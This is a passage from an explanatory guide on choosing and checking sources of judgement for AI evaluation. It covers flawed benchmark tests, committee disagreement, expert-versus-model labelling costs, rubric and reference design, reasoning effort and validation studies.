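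The same post examines the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. An evaluator who counted every paper with working code as formally verified would have been wrong about roughly one in eight.

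Checking the statement can also be a large job. In a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions that give the theorem its meaning take up about 5,600 lines of code, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Even running the checker can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the reviewer had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it.

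### Tests and answer keys with mistakes in them

Huyen advises evaluating by functional correctness, whether the output does its job, wherever the task allows it. For code, this usually means running tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software problems, was a careful attempt to do this. Each problem came from a real bug report, and a model passed if its fix satisfied the tests the project's developers had written. Three experts separately reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI chose the 500.

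Many faults survived this screening. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found material faults in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the instructions, so many correct fixes failed. OpenAI audited only problems the model had trouble with, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. But the audit found 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems were faulty.

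The tests were also no longer independent of the systems they graded. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. The problems came from public code that AI developers also use as training data. A model that has memorised the original fix can supply the unmentioned function name and pass a test that an equally good programmer who hadn't seen the fix would fail.

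OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks for closer review. Model-based investigators supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks.

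The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3% by then. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, and the engineers found this fault more than twice as often as the model-based review did.

Even sound tests cover only part of what makes code good. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes that had passed the SWE-bench tests, after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The study was fairly small, with four maintainers from three projects reviewing 296 contributions from five models, including GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Unlike human contributors, the models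 had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and newer models may do better. The result still shows that passing a test and getting a maintainer's approval are different labels, so an evaluator who wants to predict approval shouldn't treat test results as Y*.

Answer keys for multiple-choice and preference questions have similar problems. Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that benchmark builders often copy items from older datasets, errors included. To find these errors, Land and Bikel look for items on which stronger models give the keyed answer less often than weaker ones, which suggests the key is wrong. Of the items this method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. The method would presumably also flag a correct key if strong models shared a misconception, so someone still has to check the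 flagged items.

The choice of checker greatly affects how many errors an audit finds. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used three frontier models to re-examine human preference labels in a test set. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors, at least two of the three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. The models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong. The 38 unanimous cases are the safest to correct, but three models can share a bias, and their agreement alone doesn't show that the annotators were careless.

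Some questions have no correct answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a medical question that asked for a sodium correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low. The paper recommends keeping such questions and changing the answer key to "not available", so that a model earns credit for declining to calculate.

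These errors affect model rankings, which changed when *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed flagged tasks from several public benchmarks.

### What two committees make of one paper

Panels of experts that deliberate are close to what the specification describes, but two such panels often disagree. In 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a random 10% of its submissions to two committees that didn't know about each other. Each committee had its own reviewers and senior members, read the authors' replies and discussed the papers. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) analysed the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out.

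The committees reached opposite decisions on 203 papers, or 23.0%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected about half (50.6%). The 2014 conference ran a similar experiment with 166 papers and found 25.9% disagreement. The committees agreed even less on finer distinctions. One selected 29 papers for special presentation and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. An evaluator who asks experts which of two nearly equal chatbots is better should expect similar disagreement.

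Many disagreements were mild. If we count a borderline decision as consistent with either outcome, disagreement falls to 16.0%. When the organisers showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews, the member thought the paper could have gone either way in 48% of responses. The member stood by the original decision in 45% and thought the other committee was right in only 7%.

Sometimes the two committees disagreed because one found a wrong proof or a close earlier paper that the other had missed. Both would presumably have found it with unlimited time, so we can call the miss an error. In other cases experts disagreed about how much a contribution was worth, and the idealised judgement Y* may itself be split on those papers.

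Discussion brought the two committees hardly any closer together. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before the authors' replies and the discussion, and 0.586 afterwards. If the committees' errors are independent and equally large, we can estimate how well one committee's score would correlate with the average of infinitely many committees:

√0.586 ≈ 0.77

Averaging two committees would raise this to about 0.86, and averaging four to 0.92. But the average of infinitely many conference committees is still not Y*, because they might all undervalue the same kind of paper.

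An evaluator can sometimes estimate this noise without convening every panel twice. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees using past reviews from another conference, ICLR. With settings matched to the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the simulated disagreement was very close to the observed 23.0%.

### Experts or a model on a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator has $1,000 to estimate the average quality of one chatbot's answers. Housing lawyers charge $20 a label, are unbiased on average, and give labels with a standard deviation of 0.25. The budget buys 50 labels, so the estimate has a standard error of 0.25/√50, or 0.035. GPT-5 labels cost $0.0022 each, so the same budget buys about 450,000, and the standard error falls below 0.0004.

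To compare the two we need a measure that includes bias. With b for the average bias, σ for the standard deviation and n for the number of labels,

typical error = √(b² + σ²/n)

where "typical" means root-mean-square. The lawyers' typical error is 0.035. GPT-5's is almost exactly the size of its bias, so the model gives a better estimate only if that bias is below 0.035 in either direction. For experts who charge c per label and a total budget of B, the threshold is σ√(c/B).

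| Budget | Expert labels | The model wins if its bias is below |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5 | 0.112 |
| $1,000 | 50 | 0.035 |
| $10,000 | 500 | 0.011 |
| $100,000 | 5,000 | 0.0035 |

A tenfold increase in the budget reduces the threshold by a factor of about three. GPT-5 could therefore be a sound choice for a student with $100 and a poor one for a company with $100,000, even if both ask the same question. Rearranging the formula gives the budget above which the lawyers are better, here $1.25/b². That is $500 for a bias of 0.05 and $12,500 for a bias of 0.01.

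Few evaluators have 450,000 prompts, but having fewer hardly changes the thresholds. Landesberg and Narayan used 4,961 prompts. Labelling one answer to each would cost about $11 and give a standard error of about 0.0036. With that many prompts, the $1,000 threshold stays at 0.035 and the $10,000 threshold falls only slightly.

The evaluator doesn't know b. Published rates of agreement between models and experts help only indirectly, because two judges can usually agree on which answer is better while one of them scores everything too high. An estimate with low typical error can also have a misleadingly narrow confidence interval. If GPT-5's bias is 0.02, its typical error is lower than the lawyers' on a $1,000 budget, but a 95% interval from 450,000 labels would extend only 0.0007 either side of the estimate and would miss the true value. An evaluator who relies on the model should widen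 the interval by the largest bias that seems plausible.

To compare two chatbots, a lawyer charges $40 to grade both answers to a prompt, so $1,000 pays for 25 prompts. If the difference between paired scores also has a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the average difference is 0.05. GPT-5 is then the better choice if its biases towards the two chatbots differ by less than 0.05. In the earlier example, one chatbot often cited outdated law and gained an unearned 0.07, so the lawyers would be the better choice.

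The assumption that experts are unbiased is generous. Suppose the lawyers work quickly, miss some amendments and score answers 0.03 too high on average. With $10,000, their typical error is then 0.032 instead of 0.011, and buying more labels of the same kind will not bring it below 0.03. The evaluator would do better to pay for more time on each answer, even if that means fewer labels.

For estimating an average, it is better to spread unbiased experts over more answers than to pay several to grade the same one. The 0.25 standard deviation comes partly from real differences between answers and partly from the lawyers' noise. Suppose these parts have standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.15. Grading fifty answers once each gives a standard error of 0.035, while having five lawyers grade each of ten answers costs the same and gives 0.067. A panel is worth its price when discussion removes a bias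 that individual experts have, or when the evaluator needs a trustworthy verdict on a particular answer.

### A procedure for choosing

1. **Start with the decision.** Write down what will depend on the result and the smallest difference in quality that would change it. If a gap of 0.02 wouldn't affect which chatbot the company buys, there is no need to pay for enough labels to detect one.

2. **Choose a source for each aspect of quality.** A script can check whether a cited section of the housing code is still in force, a lawyer can judge whether it applies, and tenants can say whether they understood the explanation. Anything that a program can check reliably should go to the program.

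3. **Rule out sources that are not independent.** This includes a model from the same developer as one of the systems, unless there is evidence that it doesn't favour its relatives, and any test whose solutions are public. Human judges should record a verdict before they see a model's. The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro did this, as OpenAI describes.

4. **Compare the likely errors.** Calculate σ√(c/B) for the experts and ask whether the model's bias is plausibly smaller. If nobody has a good reason to think so, the evaluator should buy some expert labels before relying on the model.

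5. **Consider mixing sources.** The model can grade every answer while experts grade a random subsample, whose average difference from the model's labels then corrects the overall estimate. This beats using experts alone when those differences vary less than the experts' own labels do.

6. **Check the reference itself.** The sample should include answers that passed as well as answers that failed. An audit of failures alone, like OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, will mostly find tests that are too strict and miss those that are too lenient. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail. The trail would include the audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

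7. **Decline to make claims that the labels can't support.** If the remaining uncertainty is larger than the difference that matters, or careful panels stay divided, the evaluator should say so. Landesberg and Narayan have a rule of this kind: when a fresh sample of oracle labels shows that their correction no longer holds for a system, they refuse to report an absolute score for it.

Evidence that is too weak to support a broad claim can often support a narrower one. Suppose a housing charity has $1,000 to compare two chatbots on 400 prompts. A script finds outdated law in 20% of the first chatbot's answers and 2% of the second's, but GPT-5 scores the first 0.03 higher. Lawyers grade both chatbots' answers to 24 of the prompts and score the second 0.06 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.16. The charity can't say which chatbot is better overall. It should also disregard the first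 chatbot's small lead in GPT-5's scores, because outdated law is the sort of error GPT-5 may overlook. It can say with confidence that the second chatbot cites outdated law much less often, and that may be enough reason to choose it for tenants in a dispute with a landlord.

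## Setting up the model as oracle, and how far more reasoning helps

An evaluator who picks a frontier model as oracle still has to write its instructions, decide what material to give it, and choose how long it reasons and how many verdicts to collect. These choices can matter as much as the choice of model. In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions as judges. With a careful set-up, GPT-5.4 mini picked the best of four answers 81.5% of the time. The full GPT-5.4 did so 71.7% of the time with a plain set-up that cost only slightly less.

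### The rubric

Lail tested GPT-5.4 on 1,753 questions from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, covering factual accuracy, staying on topic, mathematics, following precise instructions, and safety. Each question comes with four answers, one of which is right. GPT-5.4 gave each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10, and Lail counted a question as correct only if the right answer scored strictly higher than the other three.

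The 71.7% baseline comes from the benchmark's standard prompt, which lists general qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity. Lail then added one sentence for each category about what mattered there. For mathematics, Lail told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning was valid and the steps and final answer were correct. Overall accuracy rose to 74.7%, while the cost per question rose only from 1.33 to 1.40 cents. Mathematics gained most, going from 61.2% to 73.2%. Lail settled the wording before running any experiments, so the gain does not come from trying many versions and keeping the best.

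The rubric in the GPT-5 study leaves out accuracy, so the tenant's question needs an added sentence, such as one requiring every legal claim to match the law now in force. That sentence would direct GPT-5 to check the legal claims, but GPT-5 would still need the current housing code to find the error.

Human graders also follow conventions that the rubric doesn't state. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave model judges written criteria for essays by English learners. In the human labels, 36.3% of ratings were in the top two of five levels, while none of the three language-model judges put more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unwritten conventions may explain the gap. But a specialised model that read the same criteria matched the labels almost as often as the human raters did, so the wording of the criteria can't be the whole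 explanation.

Judging one criterion at a time cost between 1.2 and 1.8 times as much as judging the whole rubric at once, and led to the same main conclusions. Separate judgements are still useful when an evaluator wants to cap the total score of a legally wrong answer, because the cap requires a separate verdict on accuracy.

### The reference answer

A reference answer often helps far more than a better rubric. For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for those 40, but 15 were wrong or badly reasoned, so the researchers rewrote them. Experts then marked 1,200 answers from six models as correct or incorrect, and five of those models judged the same answers.

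The table shows how closely GPT-4o agreed with the experts when it graded one answer at a time. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

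Without an expert's answer, GPT-4o was close to useless at judging responses to questions it couldn't answer itself. Letting it write its own reference first did not help. If an oracle mistakenly gives the notice period as 24 hours, it will put that in its reference and mark the tenant's reply as right. GPT-4o's successors can answer more of these questions, but an evaluator who uses a frontier model to grade other frontier models will often need it to judge questions near the limit of its ability.

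A model can write the reference, as long as the reference is correct. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average kappa was 0.69 with the experts' references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that experts had checked. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that the researchers had altered to contain a mistake. Paying a lawyer to check a draft answer to each question is therefore a good use of a small budget, since an unchecked draft can be worse than no reference.

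A single reference answer suits the tenant's question better than the question about the dying father. If the reference answer about the father were candid, the oracle might mark down every reassuring reply. The evaluator could instead list the points that careful panels agreed on, such as not inventing sales figures for the brother's business.

### Scores, comparisons and tools

An evaluator who will use the labels to correct a cheap judge needs the oracle to score on the judge's scale. Comparisons suit a close contest between two systems, provided the oracle sees each pair in both orders. Krumdick and colleagues showed their judges each pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie. The judges agreed with experts more often when comparing answers than when grading them one at a time. But the comparisons were easier because every pair contained one correct and one incorrect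 answer, so the result doesn't settle which format is better.

Limiting the scores a judge can give can also cause errors. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had models grade 1,000 attempted proofs that experts had marked from 0 to 7, with 6 as the pass mark. The prompt allowed only the scores 0, 1, 6 and 7. Three models all passed 45 proofs that the experts had failed, and 32 of these had an expert mark of 4 or 5. A judge that considered a proof mostly right had to round down to 1 or up to 6, so the scale caused much of the apparent leniency.

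A search tool can supply facts that the oracle lacks, such as the amendment to the housing code. It should search a fixed, dated copy of the code rather than the open web, which may return the same outdated pages that misled the chatbot and can change between runs of the evaluation.

A program can also take over some of the judging. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends each criterion either to an exact comparison with a stored answer or to a jury of models. In the test, 54 criteria went to exact comparison and 132 to juries. The experiment compares different juries, so it does not measure how much the exact checks improved accuracy. The main argument for exact checks is that a program gives the same verdict every time and courteous prose does not affect it.

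### Reasoning effort

Most frontier models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much text they generate to work through a problem before answering. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares judges with and without this reasoning. Reasoning helped in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps, but made little difference for short factual answers. It sometimes led to worse verdicts because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

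Reasoning can make small judges much more accurate. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), it raised the accuracy of a small Qwen 3 model by 10.5 points and multiplied the computation by 1.82. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points and multiplied the computation by 8.16.

The benefit of more reasoning varies between larger models. Grayzel ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 proofs at its default setting and at high effort, which made it reason about four times as long and raised the bill from $7.07 to $28.61. It agreed with the experts on pass or fail 84.0% of the time at both settings. Ten verdicts changed, so five must have moved towards the experts and five away. On another sample of proofs, the open model GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at its highest setting.

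The best level of reasoning effort can differ even between two aspects of one task. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests how well models judge AI agents that operate a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort identified which subgoal an agent was working on 97.0% of the time, close to the human rate of 98.4%. But higher effort generally made both Sol and the smaller model Terra worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, because it led them to overestimate feasibility. Terra at maximum effort also slightly outperformed Sol at medium effort and cost 22% less, so it is worth trying more reasoning on a smaller model before paying for a larger one.

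Some reported gains show only that one model got better at imitating another. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained small judges on the reasoning of a larger "gold-standard" model. A judge trained on medium-effort reasoning agreed with the larger model 86.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for one trained on low-effort reasoning. The longer reasoning therefore helped the small judge reproduce the larger model's verdicts, including any mistakes.

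### Repeated calls

Lail turned reasoning off and tested other ways to improve the judge. The largest gain came from averaging eight scores for each answer. Eight scores cost about five times as much as one, rather than eight times, because the judge processes the question and answer only once.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Cost per question (cents) | Cost relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score (baseline) | 71.7% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
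| GPT-5.4, one score, added criterion | 74.7% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores | 81.5% | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores, added criterion | 83.6% | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores | 79.2% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores, added criterion | 81.5% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, one score | 52.3% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, eight scores | 71.4% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Most of the gain from repeated scoring came from the first few repetitions. GPT-5.4 reached 78.4% accuracy with three scores, about two-thirds of the way from its accuracy with one score to its accuracy with eight. Mini reached 64.8% with one score and nano 52.3%, and both gained more from repetition than the full model did. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero didn't make the scores fully repeatable, and averaging eight of them still raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%.

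Three other techniques did not reliably improve on this simple combination:

- **Showing the judge an example that GPT-5.4 had already scored.** The best version raised accuracy to 73.8% with one score, but made almost no difference with eight (81.7% against 81.5%). Adding it to the category criteria lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 82.6%. Since GPT-5.4 had scored the examples itself, they could not have taught it any human grading conventions.
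- **Calling the full model more often when mini's scores varied.** A version with a limited budget reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, which is worse and dearer than eight scores from mini. Varying scores turned out to be only a weak sign of a wrong verdict.
- **Blending the two models' scores.** A weighted average reached 83.2% on the full data, which included the questions Lail had used to tune the weights. On the questions held back for testing it reached 80.2%, below the 81.5% that GPT-5.4 achieved alone.

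Lail counted every tie as an error, so averaging eight scores could raise accuracy just by breaking ties. There were 353 ties with one score per answer (about 20% of the questions) and 77 with eight (about 4%). If these were all ties for first place, the share of questions on which a wrong answer won outright rose from about 8% to 14%. If each of the original ties was between the right answer and one other, breaking them at random could have raised the baseline to as much as 82%. Averaging therefore made GPT-5.4 much better at separating close answers, but there is little sign that it corrected clearly wrong verdicts.

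A short derivation shows what averaging can and can't do. Suppose an oracle gives k scores to the same answer. Across many answers, the error of a single score has standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two scores for the same answer have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

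With σ = 0.20 and ρ = 0.6, one score has a typical error of 0.20. Averaging eight scores reduces it to √(0.04 × 0.65), or 0.16, and no number of scores can reduce it below √(0.04 × 0.6), or 0.155. This limit comes from errors GPT-5 would repeat on every reading, such as overrating each answer that cites the old housing code. Any bias that is the same for all answers is additional to this error.

Repeated calls show only how much the scores vary from one call to the next. To estimate ρ, the evaluator also needs the total error, which requires labels from a better source.

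As with expert labels, an evaluator who wants to estimate a system's average quality should usually score new answers before rescoring old ones. Rescoring is worthwhile when an individual verdict matters or when the evaluator has no new answers left.

### Panels of models

The same formula applies to a panel of different models, with ρ as the correlation between their errors. For three models with σ = 0.20 each and ρ = 0.4, the average has a typical error of 0.155. This is the same limit that the single oracle above approaches as we call it more times. A panel is therefore attractive if its members make different mistakes and are about equally good.

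Language models often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tried panels that took the median verdict, and no panel was significantly more accurate than its best single judge. On the 200-proof test sample, a majority vote of three cheap models, which Grayzel had expected to be the safest choice, agreed with the experts 85.5% of the time. The strongest of the three agreed with them 87.5% of the time at about a fifth of the cost. Averaging over four runs put a different model first, but the majority vote still did not beat it.

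The rule for combining verdicts also affects the result. On all 1,000 proofs, Grayzel's majority vote agreed with the experts 86.3% of the time, and a rule that required all three models to pass a proof agreed 87.9% of the time. The two rules differ more in how many proofs they pass. The experts passed 34.1% of the proofs, while the majority vote passed about 42% and the unanimous rule 31%. The majority vote would therefore overestimate the average pass rate by almost 8 points, and the unanimous rule would underestimate it by 3.

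Agreement within a panel doesn't prove that the panel is accurate either. Looram and colleagues found that panels of five large models split three to two on 6% to 12% of criteria, while panels of five small models did so on 29% to 32%. The small panels cost about a twentieth as much and agreed with the large ones on 76% to 90% of criteria. The comparison had no expert labels, so we can't tell which panel was right when they disagreed.

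### Whether longer reasoning approaches Y*

The idealised judgement, Y*, assumes unlimited time, information and care. Of these, raising the reasoning effort gives the oracle more time, which helps only if the oracle can use it to find and correct its own mistakes.

Some of the most recent evidence on when this happens comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When the researchers required four correct tries on all four variants, these models passed an average of only 85.8% of the families.

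Higher effort made Gemini 4 Carbon more consistent, raising its share of fully passed families from 63.1% to 80.5%. Nearly all of the benefit was in text and symbols. The share rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. Reasoning can catch an arithmetic slip because the model can recheck the numbers, but it helps much less when the model has misperceived the picture. It presumably helps just as little when an oracle has learned the wrong notice period.

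Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. For the leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly all of the shortfall came from questions it got wrong on every try. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly all four times, so averaging more tries could hardly help. The exam tests answering, not grading, and grading errors may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a better oracle may gain less from repeated calls, because its remaining errors are more consistent.

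Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, hid simple questions among irrelevant material. In one kind of question, they mentioned an apple and an orange, added probability puzzles, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. In another test, they sorted each model's answers to a question by length, and DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest reasoning to 30% for the longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and on one version of the task it improved.

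The researchers tested 2025 models on questions they designed to provoke this failure, and found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic tests. The sorted results are also hard to interpret, because a model that is already confused may write more. The same caution applies to *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which found that models often reasoned longer on legal problems they got wrong. GPT-5 scored 92.1% on one task with about 3,200 tokens (word-sized pieces) of reasoning, while Qwen3-thinking scored 78.7% with three times as many. Evaluators can learn more by changing the effort setting on the same questions than by comparing long and short answers.

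### Deliberation and questions without an answer key

A longer chain of reasoning still comes from one model, while the specification for Y* describes people who discuss an answer. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) comes closer to this by having four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash discuss a problem. One frames the problem, one proposes options, one challenges them and one combines the results. They write down their first views separately, then discuss them, and finish with a decision and a report of any remaining objections.

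Prakash tested the system on 45 tasks, including policy analysis and software design, which often have no single right answer. On the 40 non-routine tasks, structured deliberation scored 0.95 points higher than free debate among the same kind of agents. It did best when each participant held only part of the information, averaging 9.56 points. But a single model working alone scored 0.60 points higher than deliberation on overall quality, and deliberation used about 62 times as many tokens.

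The expense is acceptable for an oracle, since 62 times the price of a GPT-5 label is about 14 cents, far less than the $20 a housing lawyer charges in the earlier example. The weak overall result is a bigger problem, although these agents were making decisions rather than grading answers. The report of objections, which 98% of the sessions produced, may be the most useful part, because we need a record of why careful judges disagree on questions like the dying father's.

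Evidence on whether more reasoning helps models grade open-ended answers is less encouraging. In seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's nine test sets, model judges gave graded ratings to things like conversations, essays and assistants' replies. On all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, at both default and high reasoning effort.

Jev is a fast model that gives probabilities without writing out any reasoning. The reasoning judges repeated 96.0% of its most confident errors at default effort and 97.2% at high effort, about twice as many as independent mistakes would produce. An error here is a departure from the human labels, some of which may be wrong. In one set, always predicting the same rating matched more labels than any of the three language models did. Extra reasoning did not bring the models closer to people in this study, but the results can't show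 whether careful deliberation would favour the models or the people.

### Doubling the effort

An evaluator can test whether more reasoning helps a particular oracle on a particular kind of question:

1. Take a few hundred answers that experts have labelled carefully, without letting the oracle see the labels.
2. Run the oracle twice at the same effort and count how many verdicts differ. This gives the amount of change to expect from noise alone.
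3. Double the effort repeatedly. Each time, record how many verdicts changed since the last setting and how many now agree with the experts. Models with only a few named settings allow fewer steps, and the evaluator should then record the tokens actually used.

Suppose the oracle gives pass or fail verdicts on 500 legal answers, with these results:

| Reasoning tokens per verdict | Verdicts changed since last setting | Agreement with experts |
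|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | – | 80% |
| 2,000 | 12% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 7% | 80% |
| 8,000 | 4% | 80% |
| 16,000 | 2% | 80% |

The middle column shows that the oracle's verdicts have settled, without moving closer to the truth. The first doubling changed 60 verdicts, but agreement with the experts stayed the same, so 30 must have moved towards the experts and 30 away. If the number of changes keeps halving with each doubling, all further doublings together will change another 2% of verdicts. Even if every one of those changes were an improvement, agreement could reach at most 82%.

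More reasoning will therefore not remove most of the remaining disagreement. The oracle may lack a fact, apply the rubric differently from the experts or have learned the same error as the systems it grades, and the experts may be wrong in some cases. Returning to 1,000 tokens would give the same agreement for a fraction of the price. The evaluator could spend the savings on a search tool or on a panel to review the 100 disputed answers.

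If agreement rises with effort, as it did for GPT-OSS-120B, more reasoning is worth using until the gains stop. If agreement falls, the oracle is probably overthinking. If verdicts change between effort levels as often as they do between the two identical runs, the changes are probably noise. Grayzel's ten changed Gemini verdicts might also be noise, because there was only one run at each setting.

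The sample size also limits what the test can detect. With 60 changed verdicts out of 500, chance alone could move agreement by about 3 points in either direction, so a small gain after one doubling is weak evidence of improvement. If the oracle gives scores, the evaluator should also track the average difference between its scores and the experts', because its scores can become more consistent while remaining too high.

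When careful people stay divided on a question, the evaluator should compare proportions instead of single verdicts. In the earlier example, 12 of 20 panels preferred the candid reply to the dying father's daughter. Suppose an oracle prefers it in 60% of calls at low effort and in 95% at high effort. Its verdicts are more stable at high effort, but they match the panels' split less closely.

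## Measuring the model against a better source of judgement

We can estimate part of the oracle's error by comparing its verdicts with those of better judges, such as the housing lawyers. Researchers have run such comparisons in medicine, office work, debating, mathematics and law. Some studies found near-perfect agreement and others almost none, partly because the tasks differ and partly because the studies measure agreement differently.

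### How to run a validation study

1. Sample the answers that matter. Suppose a chatbot has answered 1,000 tenants, and 100 of its answers cite a law that has since changed. A random sample of 120 would include only about 12 of those, so it is better to take 60 of the 100 and 60 of the other 900. If the oracle agrees with the lawyers on 50% of the first group and 90% of the second, its agreement across all the answers is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 90%, or 86%. The oracle's own verdicts must not influence which answers go into the sample. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of medical language models, took this precaution when adding extra cases of the kind its judge was meant to catch.

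2. Hide whatever could sway the experts, including the system's name, the oracle's verdict and the other experts' verdicts. Blinding is rarely complete. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tried to conceal which model had produced each piece of work, but Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

3. Collect at least three verdicts on each answer, from people who know the subject, and decide beforehand which ratings to discard. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, matched physicians to questions in their own specialty and dropped 18 ratings that took less than ten seconds.

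4. Settle the disagreements, but keep the original verdicts, which show how much the experts differ. A senior expert can read the reasons on both sides without knowing which came from the model. The senior expert should also review some answers on which everyone agreed, because a mistake that the oracle shares with the whole panel will not show up among the disagreements.

5. Compare the oracle with individual experts and with the panel. With three lawyers, set one aside, then count how often the oracle matches the other two and how often the absent lawyer does. Repeat this for each lawyer. Comparing a lawyer with a panel that includes the same lawyer would make the lawyer look too good.

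6. Report the average difference between the oracle's scores and the experts' as well as the rate of agreement. Random slips by the experts lower agreement but cancel out of the average difference. The evaluator needs this average for each chatbot separately. Each aspect of quality needs its own check too. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

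### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of labels on which two judges match. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) shows that this measure can be misleading. To choose a judge for evaluating a medical app for midwives in Zanzibar, Ren tested five models on 6,853 labels from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. Physicians had marked whether each answer met a written criterion. Where the physicians agreed with one another, GPT-5 matched them 71.8% of the time, compared with 85.2% for a judge that simply marked every criterion as met.

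Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and q is the agreement we would expect by chance, then

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

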